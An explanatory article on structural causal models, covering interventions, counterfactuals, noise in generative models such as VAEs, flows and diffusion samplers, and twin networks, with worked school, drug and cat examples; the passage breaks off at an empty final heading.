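# Structural causal models as descriptions of generative processes, and what their counterfactuals can tell us about learned models

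## What is a structural causal model?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how data come about. It leaves some circumstances unexplained and computes everything else from them using fixed rules. Because the rules are separate, one can change a single rule, keep the rest, and work out what follows. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use SCMs to predict the effects of actions that nobody has yet taken, and to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different. In machine learning, the rules may be neural networks fitted to data, and sometimes the system under study is a neural network too.

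### The four parts

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM as a list of four objects, $\langle U, V, F, P(U)\rangle$.

$U$ is a set of exogenous variables, also called noise. These are inputs from outside the model, things whose causes the modeller has chosen not to explain. $V$ is the set of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes. $F$ contains one function for each endogenous variable:

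$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the values of the variable's parents, which are the other endogenous variables that are direct inputs to its function, and $u_i$ stands for the noise that enters the function. Each such function is called a mechanism. The last part, $P(U)$, is a probability distribution over the noise.

All the randomness in the model comes from $P(U)$. Given a value for every exogenous variable, the functions determine every endogenous variable. A scenario is one complete setting $u$ of the exogenous variables, also called a "unit", "context" or "situation". What it represents depends on the application. In Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016), it may be a man named Joe, or a plot of farmland with its soil, climate and wildlife. Joe has too many characteristics to list in any model, but together they determine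 his salary, and $u$ stands for all of them.

### A worked example

The same textbook has a small model of a remedial programme at a school. $X$ is the time a pupil spends in after-school sessions (the authors call it encouragement), $H$ is the amount of homework the pupil does, and $Y$ is the exam score. All three are in standard deviations from the mean, so $Y = 1$ is a score one standard deviation above average. The school assigns pupils to the sessions by lot. The mechanisms are:

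$$X := U_X$$
$$H := 0.5X + U_H$$
$$Y := 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y$$

The three noise variables are independent of one another. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell don't specify the shape of their distributions, but the units are chosen so that $X$, $H$ and $Y$ each have variance 1, which requires noise variances of 1, 0.75 and 0.07. Factors outside the model therefore account for 75% of the variance in homework but only 7% of the variance in exam scores.

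To generate one pupil, draw a scenario, say $u_X = 1$, $u_H = -0.5$ and $u_Y = 0.2$, and run the functions in order:

$$X = 1$$
$$H = 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0$$
$$Y = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.2 = 0.9$$

This pupil got a lot of session time and scored 0.9. The pupil did only an average amount of homework, because something unexplained cancelled the effect of the sessions on homework. Running the functions again on the same $u$ gives the same three numbers. Each pupil is a separate draw from $P(U)$, and a few thousand draws make a data set.

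The functions determine the causal graph. It has a node for each endogenous variable, and an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first is an argument of the second's function. Here the arrows are $X \to H$, $X \to Y$ and $H \to Y$. The graph doesn't show the arithmetic in the functions, so replacing 0.5 by −3, or $X$ by its square, leaves it unchanged. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell regard this as a strength, since causal knowledge is often qualitative. For example, most people would agree that height affects performance in basketball but would hesitate to put a number on the effect.

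Most of the assumptions in a graph are in its missing arrows. An arrow from $H$ to $Y$ allows homework to influence the exam score in almost any size or form, but leaving out the arrow from $Y$ to $H$ rules out any direct influence of the exam score on homework.

### Changing one mechanism

Suppose the school now makes every pupil do homework at two standard deviations above the old mean. To represent this, delete the function for $H$ and put a constant in its place:

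$$X := U_X$$
$$H := 2$$
$$Y := 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y$$

This operation is the intervention $do(H = 2)$. It leaves the other two functions and $P(U)$ unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrow into $H$. In a randomised trial, the experimenter does much the same thing physically by assigning a treatment at random, which disconnects it from whatever normally determines it.

For the pupil with $u = (1, -0.5, 0.2)$, session time is still 1, homework is now 2, and the score comes out at $0.7 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.7$. That number is a potential response. In general $Y_h(u)$ denotes the value that $Y$ takes in scenario $u$ when $do(H = h)$ has replaced the mechanism for $H$, and in this model

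$$Y_h(u) = 0.7u_X + 0.4h + u_Y.$$

The term $u_H$ has dropped out because the function that used it is gone. For this pupil the formula reduces to $0.9 + 0.4h$. Setting $h = 0$, the amount of homework the pupil did, gives the actual score of 0.9. In every acyclic SCM, forcing a variable to the value it already had changes nothing, a property called consistency.

A potential response describes one scenario. Averaging over all scenarios, weighted by $P(U)$, gives a statement about a population, written as $P(Y \mid do(H = 2))$.

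The sign $:=$ matters because a mechanism runs in only one direction. As algebra, $H = 0.5X + U_H$ is the same equation as $X = 2(H - U_H)$. Suppose a second model uses the rewritten form as the mechanism for $X$, sets $H := 0.5U_X + U_H$, and keeps the function for $Y$. It produces the same $X$, $H$ and $Y$ as the first model in every scenario, so observing pupils cannot distinguish the two. But under $do(H = 2)$, the pupil above keeps a session time of 1 in the first model, while in the second it becomes $2(2 + 0.5) = 5$ and the exam score rises to 4.5. The second model therefore implies that extra homework changed the result of an earlier lottery, which is impossible. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the same point with a smaller model, in which setting the effect leaves the cause unchanged: "hypothesizing future eventualities does not alter the past."

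All this assumes that the remaining mechanisms work as before. The assumption is easy to accept in the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat on the flame. With everything switched on and the knob at high, the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone then overrides the flame and sets it to low, for example with kerosene and a match. The meat comes out rare, because heat cooks meat the same way whatever lit the fire, and the gas level stays at high, because a change affects only what lies downstream.

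Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and treat it as the link between the world as observed and the world under intervention. They also point out that it can fail. Treating a patient may change how the patient behaves or how someone records the outcome, and then the function for the outcome changes too. In the school example, the coefficient 0.4 describes homework that pupils chose to do. Pupils ordered to do far more might copy from each other, so the coefficient might no longer hold, and we couldn't tell this from the three equations.

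### Three kinds of question

An SCM answers questions in three layers, which Bareinboim and colleagues call the Pearl Causal Hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the school example they are:

- Observational (seeing): if a pupil turns out to do homework at level 2, what score should one expect?
- Interventional (doing): what would the average score be if the school set everyone's homework to 2?
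- Counterfactual (imagining): Joe did homework at level 1 and scored 1.5. What would he have scored had he done 2?

The first two questions sound alike but have different answers. If the noise is normally distributed, pupils who choose to do homework at level 2 have an average session time of 1. The sessions raise exam scores directly as well as through homework, so these pupils' expected score is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.5$. If the school imposes that level of homework, average session time stays at 0 and the expected score is only 0.8. The difference of 0.7, nearly half of the first group's expected score, comes from the direct effect of the sessions.

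The gap can even reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model of a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with hypertension, a symptom that in this model only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would.

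Joe's question differs from both because it concerns one person, about whom we already have evidence, in a situation that never arose. To answer it, we first work back from the evidence to Joe's scenario. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM, some questions in the next layer up cannot be answered even with complete knowledge of the layer below.

### Shared noise

Each variable in the school model has its own noise, independent of the others, and the graph contains no loops. An SCM with both properties is called Markovian. Assuming independent noise amounts to assuming that no two modelled variables have a common cause outside the model.

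The lottery makes this independence assumption safe for $X$, since a fair draw is unrelated to talent or diligence. The assumption may fail for homework and exam scores. Conscientious pupils may do more homework and also prepare better in ways the model omits, in which case conscientiousness is part of both $U_H$ and $U_Y$, and the two are correlated. A double-headed arrow between $H$ and $Y$ usually denotes such an unmeasured common cause. The graph and the observational data together determine the effect of every intervention in a Markovian model, but often not in a model with correlated noise.

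An extreme case, also from Bareinboim and colleagues, uses two dice. The noise variables are the two throws, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and an observer learns only the sum, $S := U_1 + U_2$, and the difference, $D := U_1 - U_2$. The two variables share noise, but neither function contains the other variable, so the graph connects them only with a double-headed arrow. An observer who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show one and that the difference is therefore 0. Misreporting the sum as 2, which amounts to $do(S = 2)$, doesn't change the dice, so the difference is still 0 with probability 1/6.

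The dice also show how little we can learn about causal direction from the data. If the mechanism for the sum were $S := 2U_1 - D$, every throw would give the same sum and difference as in the original model. But setting the difference to 0 would then make the probability of a sum of ten 1/6 instead of 1/12.

Wang and colleagues note that some authors use the name "SCM" only for models with independent noise, while others use it for the functions and noise without requiring independence. The four-part definition of Bareinboim and colleagues doesn't require it either.

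### Feedback

Running a model forward requires an order in which causes come before their effects, and a model with a causal cycle has no such order. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) mentions the textbook case from economics, where price depends on the quantities that people supply and demand, and those quantities depend on price. Such a process has no cycle when it is followed through time. The cycle appears when a modeller describes only the equilibrium, or represents time too coarsely to separate the steps.

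When the equations form a cycle, they may not have exactly one solution. If $x_1 := x_2$ and $x_2 := x_1$, any value shared by both variables is a solution, so the model doesn't define a unique distribution over outcomes. If the first equation is instead $x_1 := x_2 + 1$, there is no solution.

A subtler problem is that an SCM can describe the observed world accurately and still have no solution after an intervention. In one of Bongers and colleagues' examples, two variables affect each other, and the model has solutions because a third variable's contribution happens to cancel the loop. Setting the third variable to 1 removes the cancellation. One variable must then equal itself plus a quantity that is almost never zero, so the model has no solution.

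A structural causal model (SCM) is called "simple" if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution once the noise and the remaining variables have values. All acyclic SCMs are simple, and so are some with cycles. A simple SCM always has unique observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions, and intervening on it yields another simple SCM.

### Where the formalism came from

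The earliest precursor is path analysis, which the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in the 1920s to trace the contributions of heredity and environment, using diagrams with an arrow for each cause. Econometricians of the 1940s and 1950s worked with systems of equations. According to Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, one of them, Trygve Haavelmo, was the first to simulate an intervention by modifying an equation, in 1943. In 1960 Strotz and Wold recommended "wiping out" the equation. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines expressed the operation graphically in 1993. Judea Pearl combined the graphs with the deterministic equations. He has traced the idea to a slide that Spirtes showed at a congress in Uppsala in 1991, of a causal diagram changing when someone manipulates a variable. Pearl called the resulting theory of counterfactuals "structural" in honour of the econometricians. The notation $Y_x(u)$ comes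 from a separate tradition, the statistics of experiments, and from the work of Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. That tradition starts from potential outcomes, whereas in an SCM they follow from the functions.

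## How can a random process be written as fixed mechanisms plus noise?

Most descriptions of chance are conditional distributions, which assign probabilities to an outcome $Y$ given the inputs $x$. For example, a doctor might say that 70% of patients like this one recover. An SCM instead uses a deterministic function of $x$ and a noise variable. One can always convert a conditional distribution to this form, and computers do so whenever they sample, by drawing random numbers and then calculating $Y$ from $x$ and those numbers with ordinary arithmetic.

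### Inverting the cumulative distribution

Suppose first that $Y$ is a single number. Its cumulative distribution function, $F(y \mid x)$, is the probability that $Y$ is at most $y$ when the inputs are $x$. Let $F^{-1}(u \mid x)$ be the smallest $y$ at which $F(y \mid x)$ is at least $u$. Now draw $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

$$Y := F^{-1}(U \mid x).$$

This $Y$ has the right distribution. The proof rests on one equivalence: $F^{-1}(u \mid x) \le y$ exactly when $u \le F(y \mid x)$. If $u \le F(y \mid x)$, then $F$ has reached $u$ at $y$, so the smallest value at which it does so is no larger than $y$. Conversely, if that smallest value is no larger than $y$, then $F$ has also reached $u$ at $y$, because it never decreases. A uniform number falls at or below a threshold $t$ with probability $t$, so

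$$P(F^{-1}(U \mid x) \le y) = P(U \le F(y \mid x)) = F(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $p(x)$, and we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then $F(0 \mid x) = 1 - p(x)$ and $F(1 \mid x) = 1$. The construction therefore gives heads when $U > 1 - p(x)$ and tails otherwise. If $p(x) = 0.7$, a draw of $U = 0.2$ gives tails and a draw of $U = 0.5$ gives heads.

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the inverse is

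$$Y := \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\Phi^{-1}(U),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Since $\Phi^{-1}(U)$ is itself a standard normal variable, one can skip the uniform draw and write $Y := \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon$. The homework function in the school model, $H := 0.5X + U_H$, already has this form if its noise is normal, with $\sigma = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. The pupil with $u_H = -0.5$ corresponds to $U \approx 0.28$, meaning that this pupil did more homework than 28% of the pupils with the same session time. For continuous outcomes $U$ is always a rank of this kind.

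Outcomes with many parts, such as images made of pixels, have no natural order from smallest to largest, so their distribution function has no unique inverse. One can instead choose an order for the parts and draw them one at a time, each given the inputs and the parts already drawn. The general result is Kallenberg's noise outsourcing theorem. For practically any $X$ and $Y$, there are a function $G$ and a uniform variable $Z$, independent of $X$, such that $(X, G(X, Z))$ has the same distribution as $(X, Y)$. *Generative Modeling* (Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov, 2025) uses this theorem to unify several kinds of generator. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) gives a Gaussian version and notes that any real-valued noise works if no single value has positive probability.

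As Nareklishvili and colleagues stress, the theorem establishes that $G$ exists, but it does not show how to learn $G$ from data or justify a causal interpretation. $G$ may also jump, as the coin's function does at $1 - p(x)$, and smooth neural networks approximate jumps poorly. The independence of $Z$ from $X$ does not show that $X$ and the output of $G$ lack a hidden common cause, because the construction produces independent noise for any joint distribution, confounded or not.

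### The noise in four kinds of generator

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The decoder takes a random code $z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and outputs a distribution for the data, for example a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. The encoder takes an image and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the codes that might have produced it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, wanted to train both networks by gradient descent, but the usual way of estimating gradients through a random draw was too noisy to be practical. They therefore wrote the encoder's draw as

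$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \varepsilon,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The random number $\varepsilon$ is now an input, and gradients can pass through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This is the reparameterisation trick, and the inverse cumulative distribution is one of the recipes Kingma and Welling give for it.

The same step turns the decoder into a mechanism, $x := m(z) + s(z) \odot \eta$, whose noise consists of the code $z$ and the pixel noise $\eta$. An image does not determine either one, because many codes could have produced it, each with its own pixel noise. The exact distribution of codes given an image is intractable, and the encoder only approximates it.

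A normalizing flow removes the ambiguity by design. It computes $x = T(u)$, where $u$ has as many dimensions as $x$ and $T$ is an invertible function built from neural networks and smooth in both directions. Each output therefore has exactly one noise value, $u = T^{-1}(x)$. For this reason, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) avoids the usual term "latent variable". The paper proves that flows can represent any sufficiently well-behaved continuous distribution. The proof runs the inverse-distribution construction backwards, applying each coordinate's conditional cumulative distribution function to the data to turn them into uniform noise. Discrete outcomes don't determine a single noise value. If the 0.7 coin lands heads, we know only that $U$ was above 0.3.

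Diffusion models generate an image by starting from pure Gaussian noise and removing it step by step with a trained network. In the original samplers, each step also adds fresh randomness, so the noise consists of the starting image and every later draw. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) points out that this makes the path to a given image hard to recover. Deterministic samplers such as DDIM add no fresh randomness, so the starting image is the only noise. With infinitely small steps, such a sampler follows a differential equation that can be solved in either direction, so the image and the noise determine each other.

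Real samplers take a finite number of steps, so recovery is only approximate. As *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) explains, undoing a step exactly requires the network's output at the noisier image, which is not yet known, so DDIM inversion uses the output at the cleaner image instead. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) finds the same difficulty in rectified flows, a related type of model, where the simple backward step is exact only in special cases. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which uses 20 steps, attributes visible smoothing in its regenerated images to this error. Some redesigned samplers are exactly reversible.

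In a program with a random seed, a pseudorandom number generator turns the seed into a fixed stream of numbers, and that stream is the noise. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes epidemic simulations as SCMs in which the seed sets the values of all the noise variables. The seed can seldom be inferred from the output, since many seeds may lead to the same number of infections, but whoever runs the program can record it.

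Rerunning a program with the same seed often gives the wrong counterfactual, because a change to one event can shift which random numbers later events receive. In an example adapted from Buffalo and colleagues, two people who never meet each have a 50% risk of infection. The program infects a person if the next number in the stream is below 0.5, and then uses another number to set the incubation time if the person was infected. The stream begins 0.3, 0.6, 0.1. Without a vaccine, 0.3 infects person 1, 0.6 sets the incubation time and 0.1 infects person 2. If person 1 is vaccinated, their risk halves to 25%, so 0.3 no longer infects them and the program skips the incubation time. Person 2 then gets 0.6 and stays healthy, so the vaccine appears to have protected person 2 even though it could not have affected them.

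Buffalo and colleagues show that the code contains a causal path from person 1's infection to person 2's, which the epidemiological model lacks. Each run is still a correct sample and averages over many seeds are right, but the pairing of the two runs is wrong. They fix this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that an event gets the same number in both runs.

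### Which outcomes share a scenario

To label events, the modeller has to decide what counts as the same event across scenarios. Suppose a patient has an appointment with an infectious health worker, and in the alternative scenario an equally infectious colleague takes the shift. The modeller can attach the noise to the appointment, so that the same draw is used when the colleague takes over, or to the pair of people, so that a new draw is used. Both choices give the same infection rates, but they can give different answers about whether this patient would have caught the disease from the colleague.

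A causal Bayesian network has a causal graph like that of an SCM, but each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents instead of a function with noise. An intervention replaces a variable's table with one that gives the chosen value probability 1. The graph and tables determine the observational and interventional distributions, but they do not determine how the outcome under one setting is related to the outcome under another setting in the same case.

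If 40% of untreated patients and 70% of treated patients recover in a randomised trial, then in the inverse-distribution construction an untreated patient recovers when $U > 0.6$ and a treated one when $U > 0.3$. The patients who fail to recover without treatment are those with $U \le 0.6$. Half of them have $U > 0.3$ and would have recovered with treatment.

We can also replace $U$ with $1 - U$ for the treated patients only. Since $1 - U$ is also uniform, 70% of treated patients still recover, but now they are the ones with $U < 0.7$. This group includes everyone who fails without treatment, so the answer becomes 100%. A third option is to draw the noise independently for each setting.

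| Noise used under treatment | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Untreated failures that treatment would have cured | All patients whom treatment would harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 40% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| $1 - U$ | 40% | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Independent draw | 40% | 70% | 70% | 12% |

We could not distinguish these models with a larger sample of patients or a second trial, because we never observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Using $1 - U$ for both groups would only have renamed the scenarios, leaving the answers unchanged. The answers can differ here because the renaming depends on the treatment.

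This freedom is general. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (2026) notes that the generating function need not be unique even when the noise distribution is fixed. For binary variables, *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes a family of SCMs, indexed by a single number, that agree on every observational and interventional distribution but imply different counterfactuals. Diffusion models also allow a choice, because the stochastic process and its deterministic counterpart share the same distribution of images at every noise level. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) uses the deterministic version because editing an image requires a one-to-one map between image and noise.

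*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) shows that a statement combining what happened with what would have happened has a single probability in an SCM, but only a range of probabilities in a causal Bayesian network. To get a single value from the network, Galhotra and Halpern assume that a variable's outcomes under different settings of its parents are independent (the last row of the table). They acknowledge that this assumption fails when an unmodelled factor affects the outcome under several settings. That must be common in medicine, since a frail patient may do badly with or without the drug.

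They also give an example of what goes wrong when one treats a network of tables as an SCM. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads, and we ask whether it would have landed heads had nothing been different. Updating the network's inputs on this evidence changes nothing, because the randomness of the toss is in a table. Running the network again tosses the coin again, which gives heads a probability of one half. In an SCM the draw $U$ is among the inputs, so updating on the evidence leaves only values of $U$ that produce heads, which gives a probability of 1.

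*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that counterfactuals don't need a separate formalism. It treats an SCM as a Bayesian network with additional structure, and answers counterfactuals by ordinary probabilistic inference on an enlarged network with a copy of the variables for each world. This works, but the copies have to share their noise variables, which the original network's conditional probability tables don't specify. The disagreement over whether counterfactuals need a separate formalism seems to be mostly about what to call this extra information.

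### When a generator is causal

All these constructions work for any ordering of the variables, so the wrong order can still produce the right data, as with the rewritten homework equation in the previous section. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the example of the weather and a barometer. A program that draws the barometer reading first and then draws the weather to fit it wrongly implies that moving the needle by hand changes the weather.

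The rewritten school model shared noise between the functions for session time and homework. If the noise is normal, a reversed model doesn't need to. The correlation between the two variables is 0.5, so one can generate homework first:

$$H := V_H, \qquad X := 0.5H + V_X,$$

with independent noise of variance 1 and 0.75. Keep the function for the exam score. The reversed model produces data with the same distribution as the original, and it is also Markovian. Under $do(H = 2)$, however, its average session time rises to 1 and its average score to 1.5. The correct average is 0.8, and 1.5 is the expected score of pupils who chose to do that much homework.

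We can therefore call a generator causal if replacing one of its steps has the same consequences as the corresponding action in the world. This requires that its variables stand for things in the system it describes and that it computes causes before their effects. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines when a model is valid in this sense, without assuming that the real process is itself an SCM. Computing variables in the right order is not sufficient. In the drug example of the previous section, a generator that draws the treatment and then survival given the treatment has the right order but omits natural resistance. It therefore predicts 74% survival if everyone takes the drug, when the true figure is 25%.

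A network that generates an image in one pass, by mapping a noise vector to pixels, has no such order. Read as an SCM, it has one endogenous variable, the image, with no parents. If the image is a chest x-ray, no part of the model represents the patient's age, so there is no mechanism to replace when we ask how the x-ray would look had the patient been older. A diffusion sampler has many ordered steps, but the partly denoised x-rays it produces along the way don't cause anything in the patient.

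A generator organised by a causal graph draws the attributes first and the image last. In *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) the image has the mechanism

$$I \leftarrow f_I(X, Y, Z, \mathcal{E}_I),$$

where $X$ is a treatment, $Z$ the covariates that precede it, $Y$ the attributes that follow it, and $\mathcal{E}_I$ the rendering noise, which covers visual details that the other variables leave out. Intervening on the treatment can change $Y$ and the picture, but it leaves $Z$ and the rendering noise alone.

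Neural networks are flexible enough to represent any of these mechanisms. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee et al., 2021) proves that a model with one feedforward network per variable and uniform noise can match the observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions of any acyclic SCM whose variables take finitely many values. But matching the observational distribution doesn't guarantee matching the other two, so observational data alone can't supply the graph.

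Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, measured what the graph contributes by training three versions of an image generator on coloured handwritten digits made by a known process. The version they call deterministic changes the chosen attribute and holds the others fixed. An undirected version adjusts the other attributes to fit the statistical associations, and a causal version adjusts only those downstream in the graph. In one data set, the digit influences both the foreground and the background colour. When the experimenters changed the digit, the deterministic version wrongly left the colours as they were. When they changed the foreground colour, the undirected version wrongly altered the digit and the background as well. The causal version correctly adjusted the colours in the first case and left the digit and background unchanged in the second.

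Chest x-rays showed a similar pattern. In the assumed graph, age was a cause of fluid around the lungs. Changing the fluid shifted the patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years in the undirected version, 3.8 in the causal one, and 3.5 in the deterministic one.

These results depend on having the right graph. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in one of the digit models, the causal version did as badly as the worse of its two rivals on every measure. The direction of the arrows mattered much less when the model was only used to make extra training images for a classifier that detects fluid. With newly sampled images, the classifier's average area under the curve (where 100 is perfect) was 82.3 for the causal version and 82.2 for the undirected one, compared with 78.9 without synthetic images.

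## How is a counterfactual computed when the model is known?

Joe had a session time of 0.5, did homework at level 1 and scored 1.5. To find out what he would have scored with homework at level 2, we have to work out which scenario he is in and then rerun the school model on it. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened.
2. Action: replace the mechanism of the variable we want to change by a constant.
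3. Prediction: run the changed model on the inferred noise.

We know all three of Joe's values, so abduction is just a matter of solving the equations for the noise:

$$U_X = 0.5$$
$$U_H = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$
$$U_Y = 1.5 - 0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.75$$

The action step sets $H := 2$. The prediction is then

$$Y_{H=2} = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.$$

The prediction doesn't use $U_H$, but we needed Joe's actual homework to calculate $U_Y$.

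The calculation assumes that the intervention leaves the noise alone, so whatever helped Joe in the exam would have helped him just as much after more homework. (One could instead ask what different circumstances would have led him to do more homework, which changes the noise and keeps the mechanism.)

### What the evidence adds

The average score under $do(H = 2)$ is 0.80. Among pupils with Joe's session time of 0.5, the average is $0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15$. Joe's own score would be 1.90. All three numbers come from the changed equation, $Y = 0.7X + 0.8 + U_Y$, and differ only in what we know about $X$ and $U_Y$. The increase of 0.35 from the first number to the second comes from Joe's session time. The further increase of 0.75 is the part of his result that neither the sessions nor the homework explains, which we know only because we saw his score.

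Joe's $U_Y$ of 0.75 is also suspiciously large. The variance of $U_Y$ is 0.07, so 0.75 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and with normal noise only about one pupil in 430 would have a value that high. The procedure gives a counterfactual score of 1.90 however unlikely the value is. If a school had many pupils like Joe, it would be better to doubt the equations than to trust the counterfactual.

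The do-notation can't express Joe's question. The expected score given $do(H = 2)$ and a score of 1.5 is 1.5, because both parts of the condition refer to the same world. *Causal Inference in Statistics* therefore uses a subscript for the hypothetical change and puts the evidence from the actual world after the bar, as in $E[Y_{H=2} \mid X = 0.5, H = 1, Y = 1.5]$.

The distinction matters whenever the intervention affects the evidence. In an example from the same book, salary depends only on skill, which comes from college and work experience. Suppose salary equals skill, college and experience each add one unit of skill, and half of all people have each, independently. Of the workers whose skill is now 1, half have only college and half have only experience. Had they all gone to college, the first half would still earn 1 and the second half would earn 2, so their average salary would be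 1.5. If we instead send everyone to college and then select those with a skill of 1, we get a different group, all of whom earn 1.

Some plans for the future also require counterfactuals. For example, adding 5 mg/l to each patient's current insulin level leaves patients at different levels, so it can't be represented as setting insulin to a single constant. To predict its effect, we take the patients at each current level, estimate how they would do at that level plus 5 mg/l, and average the results across all patients.

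### When several scenarios fit

Evidence seldom pins down a single scenario. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over the scenarios that remain, and the counterfactual has a probability:

$$P(Y_x = y \mid e) = \sum_u \mathbf{1}[Y_x(u) = y]\, P(u \mid e)$$

Here $e$ is the evidence, and the bracketed term is 1 if $Y$ would equal $y$ in scenario $u$ under $do(X = x)$, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities, given $e$, of the scenarios in which $Y$ would equal $y$. Because the mechanisms are deterministic, any scenario that would have produced different evidence has probability zero under $P(u \mid e)$, and the others keep their relative weights.

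The drug model from the first section has four binary noise variables and therefore 16 scenarios. Bareinboim and colleagues ask whether the patients who went untreated and died would have survived with the drug. Four of the 16 scenarios fit the evidence. In the table, $u_r = 1$ means natural resistance to the disease, and the other three variables affect symptoms, the doctor's decision and the outcome.

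| Scenario $(u_r, u_z, u_x, u_y)$ | Share of all patients | Share of the untreated dead | Survives with the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2.4% | 4.9% | No |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 44.9% | 92.9% | No |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.3% | 0.7% | Yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.7% | 1.5% | Yes |

The answer is the sum of the last two shares, 2.2%, far below the 25% who would survive if everyone took the drug. Most of the difference comes from knowing that these patients went untreated, since only 4.9% of untreated patients are resistant. Knowing that they died makes resistance even less likely.

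With continuous noise, the sum becomes an integral. For linear models with normal noise there is a shortcut, which Peña, in *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, states for any evidence. Take the expected outcome given the evidence, and add the causal effect of moving from the expected value of the changed variable to its new value. In the school model this is

$$E[Y_{H=2} \mid e] = E[Y \mid e] + 0.4\,(2 - E[H \mid e]).$$

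With everything known about Joe, the shortcut again gives $1.5 + 0.4 \times (2 - 1) = 1.90$. If we know only his score, we use the average homework level of pupils who score 1.5, which is 1.125, and the expected score is $1.5 + 0.4 \times (2 - 1.125) = 1.85$. The shortcut fails in models where the effect of homework depends on the noise, so there we have to go through the scenarios.

### Twin networks

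Writing down the distribution over scenarios can be the hard part, and in 1994 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found a way to avoid it. Rosen's *Counterfactuals* (2017) retells one of their examples with two cats and a crow.

On rainy days the crow comes to the yard with probability 60%. Bastet usually goes out if the crow is there and stays in otherwise. Oscar is afraid of the crow and usually does the opposite. If both cats are out, one chases the other with probability 95%. Bastet is indoors today. Would there have been a chase if she had been outside?

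One observer thinks so, since Bastet's absence suggests that there is no crow, and therefore that Oscar is out. A second objects that if Bastet were out, the crow would be there and Oscar would have stayed in. The second observer treats Bastet's being outside as observed evidence about the crow. In the counterfactual, we put her outside and leave the crow as it was.

Balke and Pearl represent the noise for each variable as a choice among functions. Bastet can respond to the crow in four ways: always stay in, go out only with the crow, go out only without it, or always go out. Many unknown factors, such as illness or sulking, may affect her, but only by determining which of these four functions she follows. Rosen gives the functions probabilities of 7%, 90%, 3% and 0%, in that order. For Oscar, the probabilities are 5% for always staying in, 85% for going out only without the crow, and 10%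 for always going out.

A twin network contains two copies of every endogenous variable, one for the actual world and one for the hypothetical world, and both copies of a variable receive the same noise. We enter the evidence in the actual copy, make the intervention in the hypothetical copy, and read the answer from the hypothetical copy. Here the calculation runs as follows:

- Seeing Bastet indoors raises the probability that there is no crow from 40% to 87%.
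- Moving Bastet can't affect the crow, so this probability carries over to the hypothetical world. Oscar is out there with probability $0.87 \times 0.85 + 0.10$, or about 84%.
- With Bastet outside as well, a chase has probability $0.84 \times 0.95$, or about 79%.

If we know nothing about the cats that day, putting Bastet outside leads to a chase with probability 42%, compared with 11% if we see her go out by herself. The second observer's argument is therefore right about that third question, but we were discussing a different one.

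The twin network saves us from computing and storing $P(u \mid e)$. The noise variables start out independent, so we can store a separate short list of probabilities for each. Evidence usually makes them dependent. Once we know that Bastet is indoors, for example, the crow can be in the yard only if Bastet isn't following her usual habit. We would then need a joint table for all the noise variables, which has about a million entries for 20 binary variables. On the twin network, we can instead run any standard algorithm for Bayesian networks, which sums out the variables a few at a time and may never need the full table.

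Computing the answer of 79% requires knowing the probabilities of the response functions. Conditional probabilities alone, as in a causal Bayesian network, give only bounds on the answer, as Balke and Pearl explain in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994).

### Independence across worlds

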